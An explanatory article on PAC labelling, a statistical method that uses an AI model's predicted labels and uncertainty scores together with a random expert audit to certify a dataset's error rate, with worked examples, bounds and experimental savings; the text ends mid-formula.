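# PAC labelling: using an AI model's predictions and uncertainty scores to produce labels with statistical guarantees

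## What it means to guarantee a set of labels

Probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling is a statistical method for building a labelled dataset from cheap AI labels and expensive expert labels. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) introduced the method. The user chooses the largest error they will accept and the probability of exceeding it that they will tolerate. The method then selects the items the expert must label, and the AI model labels the rest.

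Most machine learning and much of science depend on labelled data. Developers train image classifiers on photographs that people have tagged, and political scientists use labels to count how many articles take one side of an issue. Raw text and images cost little to gather, but a single label can require a specialist's time or a laboratory experiment. AI models can now produce plausible labels for almost anything at a small fraction of that cost. Some of those labels are wrong, and the user cannot tell how many without paying for some expert labels.

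### Articles, labels and losses

Suppose a research group has 10,000 news articles and wants to label each one left, centre or right. Each article is an item. Published studies have used similar labels. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 news outlets, with labels from AllSides, a website that rates political leaning through blind surveys, editorial reviews and community feedback. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used a prompt to rate news reports on a five-step scale from far left to far right.

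The expert label is the costly label that a method treats as correct. For the articles, it might come from AllSides; in other fields, it comes from a radiologist or a measurement. Somebody still has to decide what counts as correct. Baly and colleagues' centre class contains articles that lean towards centrist politics and excludes articles with no political leaning, such as sports reports. The 2026 prompt puts reports without any bias in the centre, so a sports report belongs there. Statistics can't determine which scheme the group should use.

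The predicted label is the cheap label produced by the AI model. Candès and colleagues used predicted labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for articles from the AllSides collection, and 37.7% of these labels differed from the expert label.

That percentage depends on the choice of loss, a number that measures how bad a mistake is. Zero-one loss is 0 when the label matches the expert's and 1 when it does not, so its average over a dataset is the share of wrong labels. Confusing left with right therefore gives the same loss as confusing left with centre. If the labels are numbers, the usual alternative is squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the two labels. On a scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), labelling a far-left report −1 gives a loss of 1, and labelling it 0 gives a loss of 4.

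An average squared loss is harder to interpret than a percentage. In one experiment, Candès and colleagues had GPT-4o score the sentiment of phrases from 0 to 1. The model's average squared loss was 0.021, and taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.14 on that scale. Anyone who sets a target for squared loss has to do this conversion first.

### Where uncertainty scores come from

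An uncertainty score is a number attached to each predicted label, and it is higher when the model is less sure of that label.

A classifier, a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, computes a probability for each one. If it gives an article 0.70 for left, 0.20 for centre and 0.10 for right, it predicts left, and the uncertainty score is one minus the largest probability, or 0.30. Candès and colleagues scored image labels this way, and *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score by default.

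Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. When the whole answer is the word "left", the probability of that token can replace the classifier's output. This only works if the company that runs the model lets users see the probabilities.

The user can also ask the model how confident it is. For the news articles, Candès and colleagues used the confidence GPT-4o reported, so an answer given with 90% confidence would get an uncertainty score of 0.10. For the sentiment task, they asked for a range instead, and used its midpoint as the predicted label and its length as the uncertainty score. A range from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a label of 0.7 and an uncertainty score of 0.2.

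Finally, the user can ask the model the same question several times and check how much the answers agree. Ten answers of "left" suggest less doubt than six of "left" and four of "centre". Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, CoAnnotating, which divides items between language models and people according to the entropy of the repeated answers. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and it is zero when they are all the same.

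Any of these scores can fail to track the model's mistakes. A model can state 95% confidence and be wrong half the time, or give the same wrong answer ten times. Candès and colleagues therefore assume nothing about the quality of the scores. Their guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the cost of labelling because the expert ends up labelling articles that the model had right.

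### From a random sample to a guarantee

Suppose the group has predicted labels for all 10,000 articles and wants to know how many are wrong. It draws a random audit sample of 400 articles, with each article equally likely to be chosen, and an expert labels them. If 100 of the 400 predicted labels are wrong, the error in the sample is 25%. The error in the full set is probably near that, but it could well be higher.

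An upper confidence bound deals with "could well be higher". It is a number computed from the sample that lies above the true error with a stated probability. The simplest recipe adds a margin to the sample average:

$$\text{upper bound} = \hat{\mu} + z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the size of the audit sample, $\hat{\mu}$ is the average loss in the sample, and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the losses, which is 0.433 in this example. The failure probability $\alpha$ is the chance of being wrong that the group accepts, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is a constant from the normal distribution, equal to 1.645 when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The margin is 3.6 percentage points, which gives a bound of 28.6%. Halving the margin requires four times as many expert labels. With only 100 articles in the sample and the same 25% error, the bound would be 32.1%.

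The formula is an approximation that works for large samples but can fail badly for small ones. If an audit of 20 articles found no mistakes, the formula would give an upper bound of zero, even though the unaudited articles could still contain mistakes. Candès and colleagues therefore also use a bound that is valid at any sample size.

The articles and their labels are fixed, so only the choice of sample is random. The 95% means that if the group repeated the audit many times with new random samples, the bound would lie above the true error in about 95 audits out of 100. The group runs only one audit and can't know whether its sample is one of the exceptions. The guarantee requires no assumptions about where the articles came from or whether they resemble any others, but the group must draw the sample at random rather than take, for example, the first 400 articles in the file.

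PAC labels are labels that meet the following condition:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(Y_i, \tilde{Y}_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\alpha$$

Let $Y_i$ be the expert label of item $i$ out of $n$, $\tilde{Y}_i$ its label in the finished dataset, from either the expert or the model, and $\ell$ the loss. The labels are "approximately" correct in that their average loss is at most the target error $\varepsilon$, and "probably" so in that this bound holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For example, with 10,000 articles, zero-one loss and $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.05$, the finished dataset contains at most 500 wrong labels with probability at least 95%.

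Having an expert label all 10,000 articles would meet the condition trivially, so the practical concern is the saving, the share of items that never receive an expert label. In the example, the predicted labels aren't accurate enough to use alone, since their error is about 25% and the target is 5%. To meet the target, PAC labelling gives the expert every article whose uncertainty is at or above a threshold.

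The name comes from learning theory. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) studied procedures whose output "with high likelihood closely approximates" the rule to be learned, and Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) called this criterion "probably approximately correct". In that setting, error means the mistakes a learned rule will make on future examples from the same source (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). The PAC labelling guarantee covers only the 10,000 articles in hand, not any that arrive later.

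### Why accuracy measured elsewhere is not enough

A model's accuracy on one set of articles can be very different from its accuracy on another, even when the two sets look alike. Looking up how well the model did on someone else's articles is therefore no substitute for the audit, though it would take less work.

Baly and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify articles as left, centre or right. They tested it on 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. When the training data included other articles from those outlets, BERT classified 79.8% of the test articles correctly. When they removed those outlets from the training data and tested on the same 1,200 articles, accuracy fell to 36.8%. Giving every article the most common label would have scored 41.7%.

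BERT had mostly learned to recognise the outlet, and could pick the right one out of 73 about 80% of the time. Only 3.1% of the articles in the collection have a label that differs from their outlet's, so a model that can identify the outlet hardly needs to use the article's political content. A group that saw the 79.8% figure and used the model on articles from unfamiliar outlets would have got most of its labels wrong.

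A general-purpose model, which nobody trained on a particular set of outlets, is somewhat safer from this problem than BERT, but its accuracy still varies a lot from task to task. GPT-4o, which erred on 37.7% of the news articles, erred on 24.8% of headlines about global warming when judging their stance, and on 18.6% of texts when sorting them into misinformation and real news. A much newer paper, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), used a statistical test to assess whether 18 models could replace a human annotator on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompting technique for each model, 95 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed, and the outcome depended mainly on the dataset.

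A model that labels one task well still needs to be checked on the next. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, a large language model (LLM) did better than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher, but the paper still recommends validating again for every new task.

### Four uses for a small number of expert labels

All the methods in this field buy some expert labels, then. Their inventors disagree about what those labels should secure.

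Candès and colleagues guarantee that the average error over the whole dataset, including both expert and predicted labels, is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Huang and colleagues guarantee only the predicted labels they accept, by controlling the false labelling rate, which is the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted. The other items go to people or to a stronger model, or stay unlabelled. Prediction-powered inference, described in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), corrects the final estimate rather than the individual labels. A group interested only in the proportion of left-leaning articles would compute it from the predicted labels and then adjust it by the average error found in a small expert-labelled sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025)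 tests the labelling model itself against at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 examples. If the model passes, according to the paper, researchers "can confidently rely on the LLM's annotations".

These positions differ on four points. The first is how informative an uncertainty score is about a model's errors. The methods of Candès and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues save very little unless the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. The annotator test and the basic form of prediction-powered inference don't use scores.

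A small average error may not be good enough, depending on where the errors fall. A 5% target allows 500 wrong labels among 10,000 articles, which may do no harm if they are scattered evenly. But if all 500 were on right-leaning articles, a comparison of left- and right-leaning articles would be wrong even though the labels still met the guarantee.

Three of the positions assume the expert is right and measure everything against the expert label. Calderon and colleagues instead start from several annotators who disagree with one another. Omar and colleagues observe that many applications have no ground truth to check against, so human judgment defines the correct label.

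Lastly, a guarantee may not hold if new articles come in, the company behind the model replaces it with another version, or the user keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good. A guarantee for a fixed set of 10,000 articles does not cover next month's news. The annotator test is more vulnerable to such changes, because researchers who have checked a model on 100 examples may go on using it for years.

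## The case for certifying the whole dataset

The PAC guarantee does not depend on how the labels will be used. Candès and colleagues, who published the method in June 2025 and revised it that October, want a dataset "that can be used for any downstream task". A research group might label 10,000 articles to count the left-leaning ones, then use the labels to compare outlets or train a classifier, and later share the file with colleagues who have questions nobody anticipated.

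For some of these uses, the limit on the average error also limits the error in the result. If at most 5% of the labels are wrong, the shares of left-leaning, centre and right-leaning articles are each off by at most 5 percentage points. With squared loss, the average label is off by at most the square root of the target error, so a target of 0.005 keeps the average sentiment of a set of phrases within about 0.07 of the expert's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whenever the dataset meets its target, all of these limits hold, however many questions people ask. A researcher who instead computes a hundred separate 95% confidence intervals should expect about five of them to miss the true value.

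The error limits are also loose. A 5% limit on the whole dataset allows a much higher error rate in a small part of it. A group that wants only one percentage can often get a more precise answer with fewer expert labels by using them to correct the estimate. Certifying all the labels makes most sense when many people will use the dataset for different purposes.

### The error curve and the ideal threshold

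The group starts with a predicted label and an uncertainty score for every article. The expert labels are fixed but unknown. Suppose the group lets the model label every article with an uncertainty score of at most $u$ and pays the expert for the rest. The finished dataset would then have the following error:

$$L^u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(Y_i,\hat{Y}_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{U_i \le u\}$$

Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the predicted label of article $i$, $U_i$ is its uncertainty score, and $\mathbf{1}\{U_i \le u\}$ equals 1 if the score is at most $u$ and 0 otherwise. An article with a score above $u$ adds nothing to the sum, because its expert label is treated as correct, but it still counts in $n$. As $u$ rises, more predicted labels enter the sum, and because a loss is never negative, the curve never falls.

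Suppose the group has switched to a better model, which mislabels 12.7% of the articles. Sorted by uncertainty and cut into five bands of 2,000, the articles look like this:

| Band | Error rate | Wrong labels | Error curve at the end of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least uncertain) | 0.5% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 40 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 120 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 300 | 4.7% |
| 5 (most uncertain) | 40% | 800 | 12.7% |

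With a target error of 5%, the finished dataset may contain 500 wrong labels. The model makes 470 mistakes in the first four bands, so it can label all the articles in those bands and continue into the fifth until it has made another 30. At an error rate of 40%, that takes 75 articles. The ideal split leaves 8,075 articles, or 81%, to the model and 1,925 to the expert.

Candès and colleagues define the ideal threshold as the lowest score at which the curve exceeds the target:

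$$u^* = \min\{U_i : L^{U_i} > \varepsilon\}$$

The expert labels every article at or above $u^*$. In the example, that is the score of the article with the 501st mistake.

The same model with worse uncertainty scores would save much less. If its 1,270 mistakes were spread evenly over all levels of uncertainty, the curve would be a straight line and would reach 5% after 39% of the articles. If the scores were exactly backwards, with the 40% band at the bottom, the curve would reach 5% after only 12.5% of the articles, or 1,250.

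Tied scores also matter, because a model that reports its own confidence tends to use a few round numbers. If all 2,000 articles in the fourth band had the same score, the threshold would have to include the whole band or none of it. Including it would mean certifying an error of 4.7% against a target of 5%, which would take about 13,500 audits with the normal-approximation bound. That is more than the number of articles, so in practice the expert would label the whole band.

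### From an audit sample to a threshold

The exact error curve requires expert labels for every article, so the group estimates it from an audit sample. It draws $m$ articles uniformly at random, with replacement, from the $n$ in the dataset. In the plain version, the expert labels every article drawn.

Candès and colleagues also allow sampling weights. After drawing article $i$, the group pays for an expert label with probability $\pi_i$. If it gets the label, it divides the loss by $\pi_i$. Otherwise, it counts the loss as zero. If confident articles have a weight of 0.25, the expert sees about one in four of those drawn, and a mistake on one of them counts as four. These two effects cancel in expectation, so the average over all draws is still an unbiased estimate of the loss.

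The weights let the group spend more of its audit budget on articles where it expects mistakes, which can give a tighter bound for the same money. But a mistake on an article with a weight of 0.05 counts as twenty mistakes, so one unexpected mistake there widens the bound considerably. Candès and colleagues consider equal weights reasonable in practice. In the five-band example, every weight is 1.

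Next, the group computes an upper confidence bound on the error curve at every uncertainty score in the dataset. For a score $u$, it takes the $m$ audited losses, sets the losses of articles above $u$ to zero, and computes a bound $\hat{L}^u(\alpha)$ on the average. One audit sample serves for all 10,000 bounds. The threshold is the lowest score at which the bound exceeds the target error:

$$\hat{u} = \min\{U_i : \hat{L}^{U_i}(\alpha) > \varepsilon\}$$

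The expert then labels every article at or above $\hat{u}$, and the rest keep the model's labels. If the bound never exceeds the target, the model labels everything. For audited articles below $\hat{u}$, the group can replace the model's labels with the expert labels it already has, which can only lower the error.

With zero-one loss, the group can find the threshold by counting mistakes. Suppose it makes 500 draws and uses the normal-approximation bound with $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.05$. Eighteen mistakes give an upper bound of 4.97%, and nineteen give 5.21%, which is above the 5% limit. The group therefore sorts the audited articles by uncertainty, counts mistakes starting from the lowest score, and sets the threshold at the score of the nineteenth mistake.

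### Why the guarantee holds

Any threshold at or below $u^*$ keeps the labels within the target, because the articles below it also lie below $u^*$, and by the definition of $u^*$ their losses add up to at most $\varepsilon n$. The labels can therefore miss the target only if $\hat{u}$ is above $u^*$.

Suppose it is. Since $\hat{u}$ is the lowest score at which the bound exceeds $\varepsilon$, and $u^*$ is lower still, the bound at $u^*$ was at most $\varepsilon$. But the true error at $u^*$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, again by definition. Together:

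$$\hat{L}^{u^*}(\alpha) \le \varepsilon < L^{u^*}$$

So the upper bound at $u^*$ was below the true error. A valid bound does this with probability at most $\alpha$, and the labels therefore meet the target with probability at least $1-\alpha$. (If the model's error over the whole dataset is no more than $\varepsilon$, there is no $u^*$, and no threshold can miss the target.)

This works even though the group uses 10,000 bounds to pick its threshold and each can fail with probability 5%, so hundreds could be wrong at once. The usual remedy in statistics is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of bounds. That would raise the constant in the normal-approximation formula from 1.645 to about 4.42, and in the five-band example with 500 audits it would cut the saving from 69% to about 60%.

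PAC labelling doesn't need the correction because the proof uses only the bound at $u^*$. The group doesn't know $u^*$, but $u^*$ depends only on the articles, their labels and their scores, which were all fixed before anyone drew the sample. A bound that is too low at another score does no harm if that score is below $u^*$, where any threshold is safe, or if it is above $u^*$ and the bound at $u^*$ has already stopped the search.

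The group has to end at the first score where the bound exceeds the target. Some bounds rise and fall as $u$ increases. If the group were extended to a later score where the bound was under 5%, the proof would no longer apply, because the group could pass $u^*$ when the bound at that later score was low by chance.

The proof also relies on the error curve never falling. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, gave essentially the same proof for a different problem. They point out that if the error could fall as well as rise, the bounds would have to hold at every setting at once.

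### The normal-approximation bound

The proof works with any valid upper bound on an average. Candès and colleagues use two, one of which adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample average. This bound is approximate, and the five-band example shows how far off it can be.

At $u^*$, the true error is just over 5%, so 500 draws should turn up about 25 mistakes. If they turn up 18 or fewer, the bound stays under 5%, the search continues past $u^*$, and the guarantee fails. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of this is 8.5%, which is higher than the 5% chance of failure the group had accepted.

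The damage in this case is small. Once the group replaces the 18 mistakes it found with expert labels, the chance of missing the target drops to about 6%. The chance that more than 6% of the labels are wrong is about 1%. With 2,000 audits, the approximation is better, and the chance of missing the target before any replacements is a little over 6%.

Candès and colleagues saw a similar excess. They ran the method 1,000 times on each of five datasets with a 5% target and recorded the error that 95% of the runs stayed below. With the normal approximation, this error was between 5.06% and 5.92%. Bates and colleagues tested the approximation on a million simulated samples per setting and found that it failed too often when the true error was small and the sample wasn't large. That combination is common in labelling, where people want low error rates and small audits.

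For zero-one loss, the group can instead use an exact binomial bound, which is the true error rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of seeing so few mistakes. With 500 draws, this bound permits 16 mistakes below the threshold instead of 18, and the chance of failure before replacements is 3.4%. About 250 more articles go to the expert as a result. Bates and colleagues advise always using this bound when every loss is 0 or 1. It doesn't apply to squared loss, which can take any value in between.

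### The betting bound

The other bound Candès and colleagues use comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). It is based on an imaginary betting game and is valid for any sample size and any loss with a known maximum.

To test whether the error could be as high as 5%, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the audited labels will contain fewer mistakes than that. Before seeing each label, the gambler chooses a stake. With the full stake, a right label multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.05. If the true error is exactly 5%, the game is fair, because on average the money stays the same:

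$$0.95 \times 1.05 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1$$

If the true error is much lower, the money tends to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $1 ever becomes $20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, and in general the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If the gambler reaches $20, the group can rule out an error of 5%.

The group plays this game for every candidate error $r$ at once. After $t$ audited labels with losses $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_t$, the gambler's money in game $r$ is

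$$K_t(r) = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - \nu_j(\ell_j - r)\bigr)$$

where the stake $\nu_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend only on earlier labels. The upper bound is the lowest $r$ at which the money exceeded $1/\alpha$ at some point in the sample. This is the one-sided version that Bates and colleagues wrote down. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas split the gambler's money between a bet that the average is higher than $r$ and a bet that it is lower, which gives an interval instead of a single limit.

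Any choice of stakes gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a loose one. The full stake is risky, because a single mistake wipes out 95% of the money. With a stake of 0.4, a right label multiplies the money by only 1.02, but a wrong one leaves 62% of it. The recommended stake is

$$\nu_j = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m\,\hat{\sigma}_{j-1}^2}}\right\}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_{j-1}^2$ is an estimate of the variance of the losses from the labels seen so far. When the losses vary little, the gambler bets more and the bound comes out tighter. This helps most with squared loss, where most of the losses may be tiny and a few moderate.

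An older bound, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the range of the losses, not their variance. In its simplest form, with 500 audits, it adds a margin of 5.5 percentage points to the sample average. That exceeds a 5% target even if the audit finds no mistakes, so the expert would have to label every article. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's interval is a special case of the betting method, in effect one with poorly chosen bets.

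For zero-one loss, the betting bound is more cautious than necessary. Even a gambler who knew the best fixed stake in advance would finish 500 draws with $20 only if the sample contained at most 14 mistakes, whereas the exact binomial bound allows up to 16. Candès and colleagues used the betting bound for all their tasks with zero-one loss, so they could probably have saved slightly more.

The betting bound needs a maximum loss, but some losses have no maximum, such as the squared distance between a predicted protein structure and the measured one. Bates and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no useful upper bound on the average of such losses is valid at every sample size, because the unaudited items could always include a few enormous losses. Candès and colleagues therefore used the normal approximation for protein structures. Their 2026 abstract for the International Conference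 on Machine Learning describes the method as "nonasymptotically valid", meaning valid at any sample size, but that description doesn't apply to their protein results.

Sampling weights cause a milder version of the same problem. Dividing a loss by a weight of 0.05 raises its maximum from 1 to 20, so the gambler has to bet more cautiously to avoid losing everything on one label.

### What the audit costs

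A larger audit gives a tighter bound and a higher threshold, but each audited article below the threshold requires an expert label that the group would not otherwise have needed. The table applies the normal-approximation bound to the five-band example, assuming that the audit samples mirror the dataset exactly.

| Draws | True error at the threshold | Articles below the threshold | Audited articles among them | Saving |
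|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3% | 7,068 | 209 | 68.6% |
| 500 | 3.6% | 7,283 | 355 | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 7,522 | 716 | 68.1% |
| 2,000 | 4.3% | 7,705 | 1,397 | 63.1% |

With 500 draws, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the group has to stop where the true error is 3.6%. The model can then label everything in the first three bands and 1,283 articles from the fourth, or 7,283 in total. The expert has already labelled 355 of these in the audit, which leaves a saving of 69%. The ideal threshold would have saved 81%. The margin accounts for 8 points of the 12-point difference, and the audit accounts for the rest.

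Quadrupling the audit to 2,000 draws halves the margin and lets the model label 422 more articles, but it also adds more than 1,000 articles to the audit, so the saving falls to 63%. Audits of 300 to 1,000 draws all do about equally well in this example, so the group doesn't have to choose the size precisely.

The best audit size depends on the size of the dataset, because the margin depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of articles. If the group had 100,000 articles with the same error rates, an audit of 2,000 draws would take only about 1.5 points off the saving, which would be 75.5%. PAC labelling therefore works best on large datasets, where the audit is a small part of the total cost.

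Useless uncertainty scores would reduce the saving far more than a badly chosen audit size would. With 500 draws and mistakes spread evenly over all levels of uncertainty, the saving would be 27%.

### The smallest useful audit

Suppose the model makes no mistakes at all. The group doesn't know this and still has to audit some of its labels. If just over 5% of the labels were wrong, each draw would find a right one with probability of about 0.95, and $m$ draws would miss every mistake with probability of about $0.95^m$. An audit without mistakes rules out such an error rate only if this probability is at most $\alpha$. In general:

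$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le \alpha \quad\text{or}\quad m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives 59 draws for a target error of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The number of draws grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Lowering the failure probability has a smaller effect. With a 5% target, going from $\alpha = 0.05$ to $\alpha = 0.01$ raises the minimum from 59 to 90.

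Other fields have long used the same calculation. Engineers call it zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to machine learning. In medicine, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the equivalent formula, $1 - \alpha^{1/m}$, for the upper limit on the true rate of a side effect when no patient in the trial suffers it. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) has a table of sample sizes that includes 59 and 299.

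These minimums assume the exact binomial bound. For a 5% target, the one-sided betting bound with the recommended stakes is nearly as good, at 63 draws, while the simple Hoeffding bound needs 600. The normal approximation doesn't work here, because a single correct answer would be enough to certify the model.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so for a 5% target, 59 draws are enough for 10,000 articles or for 10 million. A 0.1% target takes 2,995 draws, even if the dataset has only 10,000 articles. Those draws would land on about 2,590 different articles, so a flawless model could save at most 74% of the expert labels.

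The group can do somewhat better by sampling without replacement, so that no article comes up twice. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) shows that a sample without failures gives at least as much confidence in a finite population as in an infinite one. For 10,000 articles, if about 2,400 drawn without replacement were all labelled correctly, the group could rule out more than 10 wrong labels. With a 5% target, the difference between sampling with and without replacement is negligible. The algorithm of Candès and colleagues draws with replacement, which keeps the draws independent and the proof simple.

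Real models make mistakes, so audits usually have to be larger than the minimum for a sample with no mistakes. For a 5% target, a single mistake in the sample raises the minimum from 59 items to 93. Bates and colleagues suggest an audit large enough to bring the upper bound within 10% of the true error. In their simulations, that took about 1,000 items for a target of 10%, a few thousand for 1%, and about 10,000 for 0.1%. For a small dataset with a strict target, an audit of that size costs about as much as labelling everything.

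### Prediction sets, elections and company accounts

Candès and colleagues credit two earlier methods. One is the risk-controlling prediction set of Bates and colleagues, in which a model returns a set of possible labels for each item instead of a single one, such as all the diagnoses that a brain scan might support. Leaving out the true diagnosis incurs a loss that depends on the diagnosis. In their example, the loss is 100 for a missed stroke and 0.1 for a missed "normal". A single number controls the size of the sets, and enlarging them never increases the loss. The user picks the smallest sets for which the upper bound on the average loss stays below the target.

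PAC labelling uses the same argument but sets an uncertainty threshold instead of the size of the sets. Bates and colleagues' guarantee covers future scans, so they have to assume that the scans used to set the size come from the same source as the later ones. Candès and colleagues don't need this assumption because their guarantee covers only the articles in hand.

The other precursor is the risk-limiting audit, which checks the result of an election. In *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, Stark (2008) showed how to test a result by hand-counting a random sample of precincts, while limiting the chance of confirming a result that a full hand count would overturn. If the sample doesn't provide strong evidence for the announced winner, officials count more ballots, and all of them if necessary. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and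 colleagues, 2009) describes the first four such audits, which three California counties carried out in 2008.

Designers of earlier election audits calculated how large a sample had to be to find at least one error if the result was wrong. The 59 draws come from the same calculation. But machines and people will always read a few ballots differently, so almost any large audit finds an error, and if one error is enough to discredit the result, officials have to count every ballot. Hall and colleagues instead ask whether the audit would probably have found more errors than it did if the result were wrong. PAC labelling allows for mistakes in the audit sample in the same way.

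The mathematics is also similar. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) scores each ballot 1 for Alice, 0 for Bob and 0.5 if invalid, so Alice has won if the average is above 0.5. It then uses the betting method to find a lower bound on that average. The ballots are fixed and only the order of counting is random, just as the articles are fixed in PAC labelling. The fallback is different, because an election has one result and officials must eventually count every ballot if the evidence for that result is weak. A labelling group with a weak model can instead send the expert only the uncertain articles and keep the model's labels for the rest.

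Unlike election officials, financial auditors may have an AI model to help them choose what to check. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, consider a company with thousands of recorded transactions and an AI system that scores each one by how badly it may be misstated. The auditor wants to know what fraction of the total money is misstated. The auditor samples transactions with large amounts or suspicious scores more often, then weights the results to correct for this. Candès and colleagues liken their own sampling weights to this approach.

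Shekhar and colleagues also have a version of their method that measures how well the scores predict the misstatements as the audit goes on, and stops using the scores if they turn out to be useless. A labelling group can't do the same, because it also uses the scores to choose which articles go to the expert.

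## What PAC labelling saved in experiments, with one model and with several

Candès and colleagues tested their method on datasets that already had expert labels, so they could compute the true error of each labelled dataset it produced. The savings below come from 1,000 runs per dataset, with the target error and failure probability both set to 5%.

With GPT-4o, PAC labelling saved 13.8% of the expert labels on the political leaning of news articles, 28.1% on the stance of global-warming headlines and 18.1% on misinformation. With ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, it saved 59.6% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At a saving of 13.8%, labelling 10,000 news articles would still require 8,620 expert labels.

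The paper compares these results with two simpler policies. The first lets the model label everything, which requires no expert labels but exceeds the target error on every task. The second sends the expert every item above a fixed uncertainty score. Because that cutoff doesn't depend on the target error, it can leave too many mistakes on one task and use more expert labels than necessary on another.

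The savings are easier to judge when compared with what the same models could have saved with useless or perfect uncertainty scores. If the scores are useless, mistakes are spread evenly across them, and a model can label a share of the items equal to the target error divided by its error rate. If the scores are perfect, it can label every item it gets right, plus items it gets wrong up to the target error of 5% of the dataset.

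| Task | Model's error | Ideal saving, useless scores | Reported saving | Ideal saving, perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 37.7% | 13% | 13.8% | 67% |
| Global warming | 24.8% | 20% | 28.1% | 80% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 27% | 18.1% | 86% |
| ImageNet | about 22% | 23% | 59.6% | 83% |

The ideal savings don't account for the labels collected for the audit. With 500 draws from 10,000 items, as in the five-band example, useless scores would save about 9% on political leaning, 14% on global warming, 18% on misinformation and 16% on ImageNet. Compared with those figures, GPT-4o's scores added about 5 percentage points on political leaning, 14 on global warming and nothing on misinformation, while ResNet-152's added more than 40 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the real datasets vary in size and the betting bound is more cautious than the one in the example.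 The audit also reduces the saving more on a small dataset, which may partly explain the poor result on misinformation.

These figures come from runs with the betting bound. With the normal approximation, the labels exceeded the error target slightly more often than the guarantee allows, so any extra saving came partly from exceeding the target.

Two other tasks, sentiment and protein structure, have numerical losses. On sentiment, a target of 0.005 would mean removing about three quarters of GPT-4o's total squared loss. For proteins, the predicted label is a structure from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure prediction model, and the expert label is one measured in a laboratory. Measuring a structure can take far more work than reading a headline, so avoiding even a modest percentage of expert labels could save a lot of money.

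GPT-4o and ResNet-152 are now old models, so their savings are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve. If a better model halved the error on political leaning to about 19%, the ideal saving would be 27% even if its uncertainty scores were useless. Later papers have run PAC labelling with newer models, but mostly on mathematics, logic and programming.

### Choosing between several models

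A group may have access to several models that are good at labelling different articles. Candès and colleagues train a router, a small model that takes in each article and selects which labelling model to use.

Rewarding the router for choosing the model most likely to be right can reduce the saving. Suppose model A mislabels 20% of the articles and its uncertainty scores are useless. Model B mislabels 1% of one half and 60% of the other, or 30.5% overall, but its scores separate the two halves perfectly. If the router can't use the text to tell which half an article is in, it will get the highest accuracy by sending everything to A.

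A target error of 5% allows 500 mistakes in 10,000 articles. With an ideal threshold, model A could label 2,500 of the articles. Model B could label the 5,000 easy ones with 50 mistakes, and another 750 with the 450 mistakes still allowed. B is less accurate but saves more than twice as many expert labels, because most of the articles it gets wrong go to the expert anyway.

The router should therefore maximise the saving. The difficulty is that developers train such models by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the model's parameters and needs to know how each change affects the result. With a hard threshold, most small changes move no article across it and leave the saving exactly the same. Candès and colleagues replace the hard threshold with a smooth one. In simplified notation, the threshold $u$ is the solution of

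$$L(\theta,u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-U_i(\theta)}{\tau}\right)=\varepsilon$$

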